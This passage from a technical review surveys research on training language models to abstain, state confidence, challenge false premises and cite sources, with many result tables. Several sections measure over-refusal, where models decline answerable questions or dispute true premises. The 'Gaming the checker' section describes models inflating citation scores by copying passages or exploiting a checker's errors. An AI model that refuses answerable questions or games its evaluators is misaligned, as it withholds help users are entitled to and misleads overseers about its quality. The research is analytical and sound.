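Preference training undid much of this caution. Compared with SFT, DPO gained 10.7 points in correct answers and lost 7.6 in justified abstentions. A likely reason is that SFT trains only on the right response to a known question, whereas preference pairs also mark "I don't know" as the wrong one. But on NaturalQuestions, where the model knew only about a quarter of the answers, all three preference methods did worse overall than SFT, because they had made the model more willing to answer and this helps less when the model knows fewer answers.

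The totals depend heavily on the threshold. A model that always abstained would score 55 per cent on TriviaQA, because 55 per cent of the questions are labelled "unknown". An abstention also counts as justified even if the model had answered the question correctly nine times out of ten. Cheng and colleagues found that the total rose with the threshold, but a higher threshold also changes the labels used for scoring, so the rise does not prove that the model became better at identifying which questions it could answer.

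The effect on caution is clearer. As the threshold rose, the SFT model gave fewer correct answers and abstained more. Yang and colleagues also found that a higher threshold increased both prudence and over-conservativeness in Absolute.

Cheng and colleagues also made the threshold adjustable after training. They combined the data from every threshold and put the matching confidence level at the start of each question. The model's operator can make it answer more or fewer questions by changing that level, much as GopherCite's operator could by changing a cut-off score.

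The labels also have to come from the model being trained. When the team trained Llama 2 on labels made from Mistral's answers, correct answers fell from 28.6 to 18.4 per cent and unjustified abstentions rose from 19.2 to 27.7 per cent. However, the Mistral data also contained more "I don't know" targets, which may explain some of the change.

### Knowledge probing in Llama 3

Meta used the recipe in a commercial-scale model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls it knowledge probing. The developers took a passage from the pretraining data, prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about it, and sampled the model's answers without the passage. Llama 3 then compared the answers with the passage and rated how informative they were. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target.

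This removes the need for a human answer key, so a developer can cover any subject in the pretraining data. The judge has an easier task than the model answering the question because it is given the passage, but it can't detect errors in the passage itself. Because pretraining data contains errors and contradictions, Meta collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where these problems are common.

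Requiring answers to be consistently wrong works like a low accuracy threshold for refusal. A question that Llama 3 got right in 4 of 10 samples would presumably not receive a refusal.

### Open-book questions and US-Tuning

In all these methods, the model has to judge its own memory, but for a question like the one about the whaling treaty, it has to judge a supplied text. *Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) introduced US-Tuning, a two-stage method for such questions.

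The test used ambiguous questions that a data set had already split into more precise ones, each with its own passage. Swapping the passages produced 3,320 questions whose passages were closely related but did not contain the answer. For instance, a question about the 1887 discovery of the photoelectric effect might come with a passage about the 1905 theory. The prompt included an instruction to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient.

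The first stage teaches the model only to label a passage "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The table shows how this stage and further training affected Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Accuracy when the passage has the answer | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages of US-Tuning | 79.7% | 93.0% |

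After the first stage, the model too often judged passages insufficient. Training on ordinary question-answering data corrected this, but the model then almost never abstained. When asked only whether a passage was sufficient, it was still right 66.7 per cent of the time. It could often detect that the answer was missing, but it did not follow the instruction to abstain.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less sensitive to instructions. Every question in the ordinary data had an answer, so the instruction about "Not Provided" never affected the correct response, and the model learned to ignore it. Their second stage uses 300 ordinary questions with extra instructions that change the response, for example by setting its length or tense. GPT-4 wrote the target answers and revised them until they followed every instruction. The model then followed the abstention instruction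 too, although no question in this stage required it to abstain.

The second stage alone achieved little, with 59.0 per cent accuracy on insufficient passages. The full method can still cause over-refusal. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it raised accuracy on insufficient passages from 57.4 to 79.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on sufficient ones from 94.2 to 84.7 per cent.

### Is refusal a "meta-skill"?

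Zhang and colleagues concluded from their multi-task results that refusal is a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and apply to others. If so, developers would not need examples of every kind of question a model should decline.

Cheng and colleagues' results offer some support. Their SFT model was trained only on TriviaQA, but it justifiably abstained more often on NaturalQuestions than the prompted model did. It also declined 98 per cent of questions about invented entities, though these are easy to recognise and prompting alone reached 92 per cent.

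Refusal transfers less well when the format changes. Yang and colleagues' Multisample model scored only 9.5 per cent for prudence on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Adding 284 MMLU questions to its training data raised this to 79.0 per cent, but over-conservativeness rose to 44.6 per cent. Li and colleagues found that honesty training on closed-book questions barely helped with insufficient passages, raising accuracy from the untrained model's 58.3 per cent to 61.1 per cent.

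The effect of refusal training also depends on the cause of the error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on a model's knowledge of the subject from errors that don't. A LLaMA model trained to refuse on the second kind refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of new questions where it had related knowledge. This fits the behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to discuss an unknown name but credited a researcher it recognised with a paper he did not write.

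Refusal can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction at test time, the model never abstained correctly. Yang and colleagues gave their model the same permission to abstain in training and testing, so their main results do not show whether it would abstain without that permission. Cheng and colleagues' SFT model needed no such instruction, which suggests that the outcome depends on the training setup.

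The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Zhang and colleagues made. Models can learn to decline unfamiliar questions that resemble their training examples, but they do not reliably extend this to new formats or to familiar subjects.

### Stating a degree of confidence

Whatever its threshold, a model that either answers or abstains doesn't show the user whether its best answer has a 40 per cent or a 4 per cent chance of being right. It could instead give that answer with a percentage and let the user decide whether that is good enough. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early experiment that trained GPT-3 to do this with figures such as "61%".

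Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state their confidence without first estimating what it should be. The model answers a question and then gives a number from 0 to 100. An automatic check sets y to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training tries to reduce

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability that the model states i per cent. This adapts the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

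The average loss is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 40 per cent, the average loss is 0.6 for saying "100%", 0.4 for "0%" and 0.24 for "40%". Training needs just one graded answer per question, because the averaging happens across many questions.

The team trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on that data set and four others. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

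| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | All five data sets, before | All five data sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 4.1 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 18.8 |

The improvement was large for Llama and Ministral but modest for Qwen, which remained badly overconfident. It also carried over unevenly, with Llama's gap falling from 19.0 to 3.9 points on trivia questions but only from 14.7 to 13.9 on StrategyQA, whose questions leave the reasoning steps unstated.

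A small gap between confidence and accuracy does not guarantee useful percentages. A model that was right 60 per cent of the time and gave every answer 60 per cent confidence would have no gap, but its percentages would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained models were also more reliable than the original models at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

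Even a well-calibrated percentage shows only how likely the answer is to be right. If a question rests on a false premise, a user who sees "5% confident" has reason not to trust the answer but doesn't learn that the premise is false.

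## 2024 to 2026: Over-refusal, its causes and its remedies

Training a model on its own errors to say "I don't know" also makes it answer fewer questions correctly, as Cheng and colleagues' SFT model showed. Their strict threshold for counting a question as "known" explains part of that loss. But Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that labels based only on right and wrong answers mislead a model in two ways.

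### Labels that contradict each other or go stale

In a static conflict, two nearly identical questions get opposite labels. Asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in, a model answers "Chicago", and the training data keep that answer as the target. The model also answers "Chicago" for Chicago Rockford International Airport, but that airport is in Rockford, so the target becomes "I don't know". The model represents the two questions in almost the same way internally, so training it to decline one can easily make it decline the other.

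Zhu and colleagues looked for such pairs by comparing the model's internal state on each question whose answer had been replaced with "I don't know" with its state on every question whose answer had been kept. They found many near-matches in several combinations of model and data set.

In a dynamic conflict, the model's knowledge changes during training but the label does not. When asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United", a model first answered one. The correct answer was three, so the target became "I don't know". Partway through training, the model began to answer three, but training then pushed it away from the correct answer. R-Tuning probably had this problem, since its labels recorded what the model knew before fine-tuning.

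To see how common such changes are, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69 per cent of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 0.5. This figure includes small rises, such as from 0.1 to 0.2, so the share of questions that became answerable may be much lower.

### CRaFT

Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data before fine-tuning:

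1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open-ended questions, certainty is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions it answers most correctly and certainly, then measure its correctness on all the questions again.
3. Keep the original answers to questions above a correctness threshold. Of the questions below it, keep only those on which the copy did worse than the original.
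4. From these two groups, select the known questions with the most certain answers and the unknown questions with the least certain ones. Change the targets for the unknown ones to "I don't know".
5. Fine-tune the original model on the selected questions.

The third step removes labels likely to become outdated. The fourth would probably remove the Rockford question, because the model is likely to be as certain about Rockford as about O'Hare. The drawback is that the model gets little training in declining questions on which it is confidently wrong.

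To compare methods, the team devised a "truthful helpfulness score". Its geometric definition reduces to

score = c − w × (c₀ ÷ w₀)

where c and w are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ are the percentages before it. The original model scores 0, and so does one that always abstains. The penalty for an error depends on how good the original model was. On MMLU, a wrong answer costs about 0.9 points for Llama 2 7B but 2.0 for Llama 3 8B.

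The table compares CRaFT with labelling by correctness alone. The remaining percentages are mostly abstentions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Score | Llama 3 8B, MMLU: right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 46.0 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 |
| Correctness and certainty | 45.2 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 |
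| Full CRaFT | 38.5 | 12.9 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 34.0 |

CRaFT has the best scores but gives the fewest right answers. Across two models and four data sets, it gave more right answers than correctness-only labelling in only one of eight comparisons. The gain in score therefore comes from avoiding errors, and the results do not support the claim that CRaFT reduces over-refusal. With CRaFT, Llama 3 made 12.0 fewer errors per 100 questions on MMLU and gave 10.6 fewer right answers. A user who minds an error about as much as a missing answer would barely notice an improvement. The version that used certainty but ignored changes in knowledge did recover about 4 points of right answers on TriviaQA, but its errors also rose by 2.2 points.

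### GRAIT

In *GRAIT*, a largely overlapping team (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selected training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's parameters. If two examples have gradients pointing in similar directions, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. The team measured this with the dot product of the two gradients, which is large and positive when they point the same way.

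GRAIT first calculates the average gradient of all the "I don't know" examples. It keeps those whose own gradients match this average best, because they should teach refusal most efficiently. It then gives each selected example a weight based on

s = g · (u − k)

where g is the example's gradient, u is the average gradient for saying "I don't know" to unknown questions, and k is the average gradient for saying it to known ones. An example gets a high weight if it teaches the model to decline unknown questions without also teaching it to decline known ones. The weight is proportional to e^(s ÷ 0.05), so an example with s of 0.07 counts 2.7 times as much as one with s of 0.02.

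The next table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers in GRAIT's comparison. The TriviaQA figures for CRaFT differ from those above because GRAIT trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 52.2 right, 35.9 wrong | 56.6 right, 28.3 wrong | 44.5 right, 39.6 wrong | 63.9 right, 21.6 wrong |
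| CRaFT | 47.8 right, 28.1 wrong | 57.8 right, 27.7 wrong | 43.9 right, 36.4 wrong | 53.3 right, 9.6 wrong |
| GRAIT | 43.6 right, 18.4 wrong | 55.3 right, 18.3 wrong | 43.5 right, 27.1 wrong | 50.4 right, 6.9 wrong |

GRAIT makes far fewer errors than CRaFT, and on three of the four tests it loses at most a few more right answers. But most of the benefit comes from selecting examples that teach refusal. The weighting, which is meant to prevent over-refusal, raised the share of right answers by only 0.3 to 1.7 points across the eight tests.

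Zhu and colleagues concluded that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. A training example's effect on refusing unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its effect on refusing known ones, which means that few examples teach a model to refuse only unknown questions. The method also did not carry over to NaturalQuestions, where its truthful helpfulness scores were 0 for Llama 2 and −4.4 for Llama 3. The original models scored 5.6 and 5.0, respectively, when simply told that they could say "I don't know".

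Other researchers are looking for better labels. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds the training set from a model's internal beliefs, aiming to limit both over-refusal and invented answers.

An independent test suggests that the trade-off is hard to escape. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft* and gave them passages from an old copy of its wiki. Of these questions, 700 could be answered from the old wiki and 300 concerned later additions to the game. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, acknowledged that it lacked the answer to 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones. It and two other models fine-tuned to abstain did about as well as the best untuned models that were equally cautious,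 so fine-tuning had shifted them along the existing trade-off without improving it.

### When irrelevant documents cause refusals

Supplying documents can make a model refuse a question it could have answered from memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a model that can correctly answer from memory that the 2022 Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, but responds "I don't know" when given a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those games.

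The team first estimated what each model knew by sampling its answers without documents. It then asked the questions again with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. With no documents, Qwen 2.5 7B refused none of the questions it should have been able to answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5 per cent of them. With one relevant passage and nine irrelevant ones, it again refused none.

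The researchers then compared R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which includes passages in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant passages and trained the model to give the correct answer if it already knew it and to refuse otherwise. Two others included relevant passages and always trained the model to give the correct answer. In the table, overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals. The Brier score measures calibration, and lower is better.

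| Training | Over-refusal, 10 irrelevant | Overall accuracy, 10 irrelevant | Brier score, 10 irrelevant | Over-refusal, 1 relevant and 9 irrelevant | Overall accuracy, 1 relevant and 9 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-Tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 | 17.1% | 78.7% |
| In-context, relevant passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 | 0% | 82.7% |
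| In-context, both kinds | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 | 0% | 82.0% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when every passage was irrelevant. Overall accuracy still rose because the model also declined many more questions it could not answer. In-context fine-tuning on irrelevant passages worked much better in that situation, but the model then made less use of relevant passages. The last two versions never refused, so they had no over-refusal.

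The best-calibrated model in this test was therefore one that never refused, and R-Tuning made refusals more accurate overall but worsened calibration. Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to changes in how well the models ignored irrelevant passages and used relevant ones. With ten irrelevant passages, the untrained model correctly answered 19.1 per cent of the questions it knew. This fell to 13.8 per cent after R-Tuning but rose to between 63 and 69 per cent after in-context fine-tuning. R-Tuning taught the model to refuse more readily without helping it use what it knew when given distracting text. A model can also know the answer to a question and still refuse it in every sample, and this consistency looks like confidence even though the refusal is wrong.

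The team's remedy compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. If the model is fairly certain without them, the system can ignore them and answer from memory. If the documents greatly reduce its uncertainty, they probably contain the answer. Refusal is an option only when neither source seems sufficient. For the model trained on irrelevant passages, this method reduced over-refusal to 17.6 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for a simple uncertainty threshold, and raised overall accuracy from 67.3 to 72.9 per cent. However, every passage in this test was irrelevant. The method is also slower and uses more computation because it generates answers both with and without documents.

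### Challenging premises that are true

A model can also wrongly tell users that they are mistaken. Wang and colleagues measured how often methods for catching false premises cause this error, using four benchmarks that each contain both false-premise and ordinary questions. (QA)2 consists of search queries, and CREPE consists of Reddit questions. Syn-QA2 is built by altering facts in a database, which produces questions such as when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a language model wrote and physicians checked.

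Most of the methods change only the prompt or add steps before the answer:

- **Direct answering** makes no mention of false premises.
- **Warning** tells the model to look for errors before it answers.
- **Identification first** asks whether the question contains a false assumption, then uses the verdict to write a response.
- **Prompt optimisation** repeatedly rewrites the instructions to improve scores, either on false-premise questions alone or on both kinds.
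- **Extract and check** lists the question's assumptions and fact-checks each one. PreWoMe is a variant of this.

The team also tried switching off certain attention components and ran one fine-tuning baseline. It tested several open models and Gemini 3 Flash, with varying amounts of supporting evidence.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. A false-premise question earned 5 for a clear and accurate correction. An ordinary question earned 5 if the model answered without disputing it, so "performance on ordinary questions" here means the absence of false challenges, whether or not the answer was right. On the three benchmarks other than Cancer-Myth, the judge matched the consensus of human annotators at least as well as individual annotators did. The team did not check the judge on Cancer-Myth, which would have required medical expertise.

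The table gives the percentage of Gemini's responses that earned 5 when it had no supporting passages.

| Method | Cancer-Myth: false-premise | Cancer-Myth: ordinary | CREPE: false-premise | CREPE: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 29 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Warning | 54 | 55 | 56 | 82 |
| Identification first | 92 | 5 | 81 | 37 |
| Prompt optimised on false premises | 97 | 21 | 81 | 78 |
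| Prompt optimised on both kinds | 50 | 96 | 81 | 86 |
| Extract and check | 57 | 63 | 70 | 93 |
| PreWoMe | 87 | 55 | 71 | 95 |

The trade-off between correcting false premises and disputing true ones appeared across models and benchmarks, but its size varied greatly. On Cancer-Myth, optimising the prompt on both false-premise and ordinary questions raised the score on false-premise questions by 21 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by 4. On CREPE, direct answering corrected 70 per cent of false premises, and extracting and checking assumptions brought no improvement.

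The weak point is fact-checking. Given correctly extracted assumptions from Cancer-Myth, Gemini rejected 93 per cent of the false ones but accepted only 33 per cent of the true ones. A version of Llama trained on clinical material did no better, rejecting 95 per cent of the false ones and accepting 31 per cent of the true ones. Gemini accepted 74 per cent of the true assumptions in Syn-QA2, and web search raised this only to 76 per cent. Even at these rates, a model would wrongly challenge many questions that contain several assumptions. At 74 per cent, a question with three true assumptions would pass all three checks only 41 per cent of the time (0.74³) if the errors were independent.

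A checker may treat a statement as false because it finds no support for it. Thakur and colleagues saw models do this with copper horse armour, a real *Minecraft* item that was missing from the old wiki. Qwen3 32B answered that the game had no such item and that it would therefore provide no protection. The item actually provides four armour points, and the model could accurately have answered that it couldn't find it.

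These results are mainly about prompting. The only fine-tuning baseline used one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and followed the FalseQA recipe. On Cancer-Myth, the fine-tuned model disputed every ordinary question. But the data set had no answers to its ordinary questions, so the ordinary training examples came from a science test instead, and the model could have learned that any question about cancer has a false premise. On CREPE, where both kinds of training question came from the same forum, fine-tuning did not improve corrections. This is too little evidence to conclude that fine-tuning must cause the same trade-off.

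### How much the mix of questions matters

Many benchmarks contain a far higher share of false premises than ordinary use does, so they can overstate the benefit of challenging users. Wang and colleagues' more realistic estimate, that about 13 per cent of questions contain a false premise, comes from 100 questions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two annotators agreed on 85 per cent of the labels. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 8 to 21 per cent.

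They used this share to weight the two scores:

overall score = 0.13 × false-premise score + 0.87 × ordinary score

The scores in this example are illustrative.

| Imaginary model | False-premise score | Ordinary score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely challenges | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.44 |
| Often challenges | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.63 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of false-premise and ordinary questions, the second model would score 4.0 and the first 3.4. When only 13 per cent of questions have false premises, the second model scores clearly lower, because its gain of 2.5 points applies to far fewer questions than its loss of 1.3. It would score higher only if more than 34 per cent of questions had false premises. Wang and colleagues found that direct answering had the best weighted score in their experiments and that identification first had the worst.

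One reply is that false premises are more common in fields such as medicine, and that missing one does more harm there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people without medical or legal training probably make more false assumptions in those fields, but give no figures. Their WildChat sample may also understate how common false premises are, because annotators could discard questions that required expertise to judge. The weighted score gives equal value to a point on either kind of question, so it does not reflect any difference in harm. In the example, the second model would also win at a 13 per cent share if a point on a false-premise question were worth at least 3.5 times as much as a point on the other kind.

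This is a good reason not to apply the 13 per cent figure everywhere, but it does not justify every method that catches more false premises. On Cancer-Myth, when Gemini answered directly without supporting passages, it averaged 2.19 on false-premise questions and 5.00 on ordinary ones. When it identified false premises first, it averaged 4.70 and 1.21. That is an improvement only if more than about 60 per cent of questions have false premises or, at a 13 per cent share, if a point on a false-premise question is worth more than ten times a point on an ordinary one. The prompt optimised on both kinds of question scored 3.01 and 4.89, which is better than answering directly if more than about 12 per cent of questions have false premises. With other amounts of evidence, this break-even point ranged from 6 to 19 per cent.

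False challenges can also do serious harm in medicine. In one ordinary question from Cancer-Myth, the asker's pregnant wife has breast cancer, and her oncologist has recommended ending the pregnancy. A model that wrongly disputed this recommendation could undermine the couple's trust in sound advice. The medical argument therefore supports methods that distinguish false premises from true ones more than it supports making models readier to challenge premises in general.

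### Deciding when to check a premise

Wagner tested a way to make a model challenge premises more selectively without retraining it. After the model processes a question, a probe, here a simple classifier, uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the premise is sound. If the premise looks doubtful, the system adds an instruction to point out any false assumption. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

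The main experiment used 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which had been used to train the probe. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the models challenged. The random policy sent as many questions for checking as the probe did.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B: false premises | Llama 3.1 8B: sound premises | Qwen 2.5 7B: false premises | Qwen 2.5 7B: sound premises |
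|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| Check at random | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Check when the probe is doubtful | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The instruction alone made Qwen challenge sound premises slightly more often than false ones. Llama told one user that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The probe made both models far more selective about which premises they challenged, but they missed more than half of the false ones.

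The improvement looks smaller when most questions are sound. Given 1,000 questions, 130 of them with false premises, Llama would make about 96 correct challenges and 496 false ones if it always checked. With the probe, it would make about 55 correct and 122 false ones, raising the share of justified challenges from 16 to 31 per cent.

The probe is limited by how clearly the model's internal state separates false-premise questions from sound ones. Given one of each from CREPE, Llama's probe would rank them correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for asking the model directly and 50 per cent for guessing. The probe also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of most commercial models do not have.

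A model may be right to challenge a premise but still correct it wrongly. In an automatic comparison, only 53 per cent of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched CREPE's reference corrections. Some of the others may have been valid corrections in different words, but some replaced the user's mistake with a new one.

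## 2023 to 2026: Finer rewards for citations

Developers can label training questions for abstention by comparing a model's answers with an answer key, but checking a citation requires reading the source and deciding whether it supports the sentence. This was slow work for WebGPT's contractors. From 2023, researchers gave most of it to entailment models, which predict whether a sentence follows from a passage. Human raters answer a similar question when they apply AIS. Entailment models use so little compute that developers can check every citation a model writes during training.

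Most later work uses ALCE, a test that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It draws up to 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. Questions in ASQA are ambiguous and need several short answers, those in QAMPARI need a list, and those in ELI5 need an explanation. The system receives 100-word passages and cites them after each sentence. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model called TRUE then checks the citations.

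### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of sentences that follow from their cited passages taken together. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and aren't redundant. A citation is redundant if its passage alone doesn't support the sentence but the other cited passages together do.

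Suppose passage A gives Einstein's date and place of birth, passage B explains why he won the Nobel Prize, and passage C describes the theory of relativity. A model writes three sentences with four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. | A | Yes | A |
| He won the Nobel Prize for discovering the law of the photoelectric effect. | B and C | Yes | B |
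| He moved to the United States in 1933. | C | No | None |

Recall is two sentences out of three, or 67 per cent. Precision is two citations out of four, or 50 per cent. Their harmonic mean, citation F1, is 57 per cent. The third sentence is true but fails because passage C doesn't mention the move.

Gao and colleagues found that TRUE's verdicts matched human ones for 85.1 per cent of sentences but only 77.6 per cent of citations. One reason is that human raters gave credit for partial support, which TRUE can't detect. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it. A reader might welcome the second citation, but ALCE counts it as redundant.

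### Training against the checker

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into training rewards. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on cited answers from ChatGPT, because the base model rarely cited anything. In the reward training that followed, a response gained or lost 0.2 points for each key fact it should contain, each sentence and each citation.

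In the Einstein example, the three sentences earn 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 points. Reinforcement learning assigns these points to the end of each sentence, and the points for each citation to its closing bracket. The model therefore gets a penalty where it cited passage C. A single total for the whole answer would not show which citation was at fault.

The team combined this with rejection sampling. They generated several versions of each sentence, kept the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the model on the best complete answer. About 3,000 training questions were enough to produce the results below. Correctness is the percentage of key facts that the answers contain.

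| Model | ASQA: correctness | ASQA: recall | ASQA: precision | ELI5: correctness | ELI5: recall | ELI5: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B imitating ChatGPT | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Same, then one overall reward | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 11.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Same, then separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

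The rewards for correctness and citation partly conflict. When the team ran rejection sampling on ELI5 without the citation rewards, correctness rose from 11.9 to 13.6 per cent, but citation recall fell from 61.3 to 41.1 per cent. When the model states a fact from memory that is not in the passages, it helps correctness but hurts citation recall.

Better citations also did little to improve accuracy. On questions from specialists in various fields, the full training raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3 to 66.1 per cent, but the share of claims that were factual stayed at about 84 per cent.

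Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, managed without reinforcement learning. They started with just four example answers with citations and repeated a simple cycle:

1. Sample varied answers from the model, and swap some of their citations for others.
2. Score each answer with AlignScore, a small model that checks whether a text is consistent with its source.
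3. Keep only answers that pass a threshold for correctness, citation recall and citation precision.
4. Fine-tune the model on those answers.

The fine-tuning gives more weight to words that affect the AlignScore result, so a name counts for more than "of". MistralOrca, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached a citation F1 of 81.5 on ASQA, compared with 62.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples. Human judges, who rated 90 answers from each model across three data sets, put the figures at 91.5 and 72.7. On ELI5, where the search often found nothing useful, the new model still kept to the passages, and the judges rated its answers less informative, at 3.3 out of 5 against 4.1.

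### Gaming the checker

Rewarding citation scores alone would train a model to copy passages, because copying a passage is the surest way to write a sentence that follows from it. When Aly and colleagues submitted the retrieved passages as answers, citation recall and precision both reached 98 per cent. The copying was detectable only in ALCE's separate fluency score, which fell from 80 to 12.

They also tried citing every passage after every sentence. Precision fell from 84 to 36 per cent, as it should. Recall also fell, from 84 to 76 per cent, even though adding evidence to a supported sentence cannot make it unsupported. *ALiiCE* suggests that this happens because several passages together can be too long for the entailment model to process in full, or can distract it from the relevant part.

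ALCE's combination of measures catches these crude tricks but is less able to catch a model that has learned the checker's particular mistakes. Aly and colleagues repeated a simplified version of their training with four different checkers.

| Checker used in training | Accuracy score of the checker | Citation F1 of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-based model | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
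| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Another T5-based model | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Apart from TRUE, better checkers produced better citations. Based on that pattern, using TRUE should have led to a citation F1 of about 73. The actual score was 8 or 9 points higher, probably because ALCE also uses TRUE to grade the results.

Huang and colleagues used TRUE for both training and evaluation, so it may overstate their model's lead over ChatGPT. Their comparison of separate and overall rewards is more reliable because both rewards came from TRUE. Gao and colleagues measured this overstatement directly by having ChatGPT write four answers to each question and keeping the one TRUE scored highest. On ASQA, citation recall rose by 8.6 points when measured by TRUE but by 4.6 when judged by people. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, so human judgments confirmed most of the improvement.

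### Rewards from exact matches

A developer can avoid the entailment model's mistakes by rewarding something a program can match exactly. *Verifiable by Design* does this with a method called Quote-Tuning. The model answers from memory, without any documents, and a program measures how much of the response repeats Wikipedia word for word:

score = 25-character stretches found in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character stretches in the response

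The researchers sampled several responses to each of 20,000 questions from NaturalQuestions. They paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones of similar length and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The average score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent. Picking the best of 32 responses from the original model gave 50.4 per cent. When asked who had won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award most often, the original model answered LeBron James, while the trained model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and repeated Wikipedia's wording about his record.

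However, 25 characters is only about five words, and the score does not measure whether the quoted pieces belong together. Wikipedia states that Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times" and that Michael Jordan "won the award five times". The false sentence "Michael Jordan won the award a record six times" contains 23 stretches of 25 characters, and 14 of them appear in Wikipedia's two statements, so it would score at least 61 per cent, about the same as the trained model's correct answer.

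*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for matching citations instead of wording. The model reads a passage from a computer science paper with one citation removed and has to find the cited paper. It has five actions, which it can use to search an index of research papers or inspect the results. It must choose a paper it has retrieved, so it can't invent a reference. The reward is 1 for the right paper and 0 for any other.

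The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each passage eight times and scores each attempt relative to the group. If two of the eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that passage.

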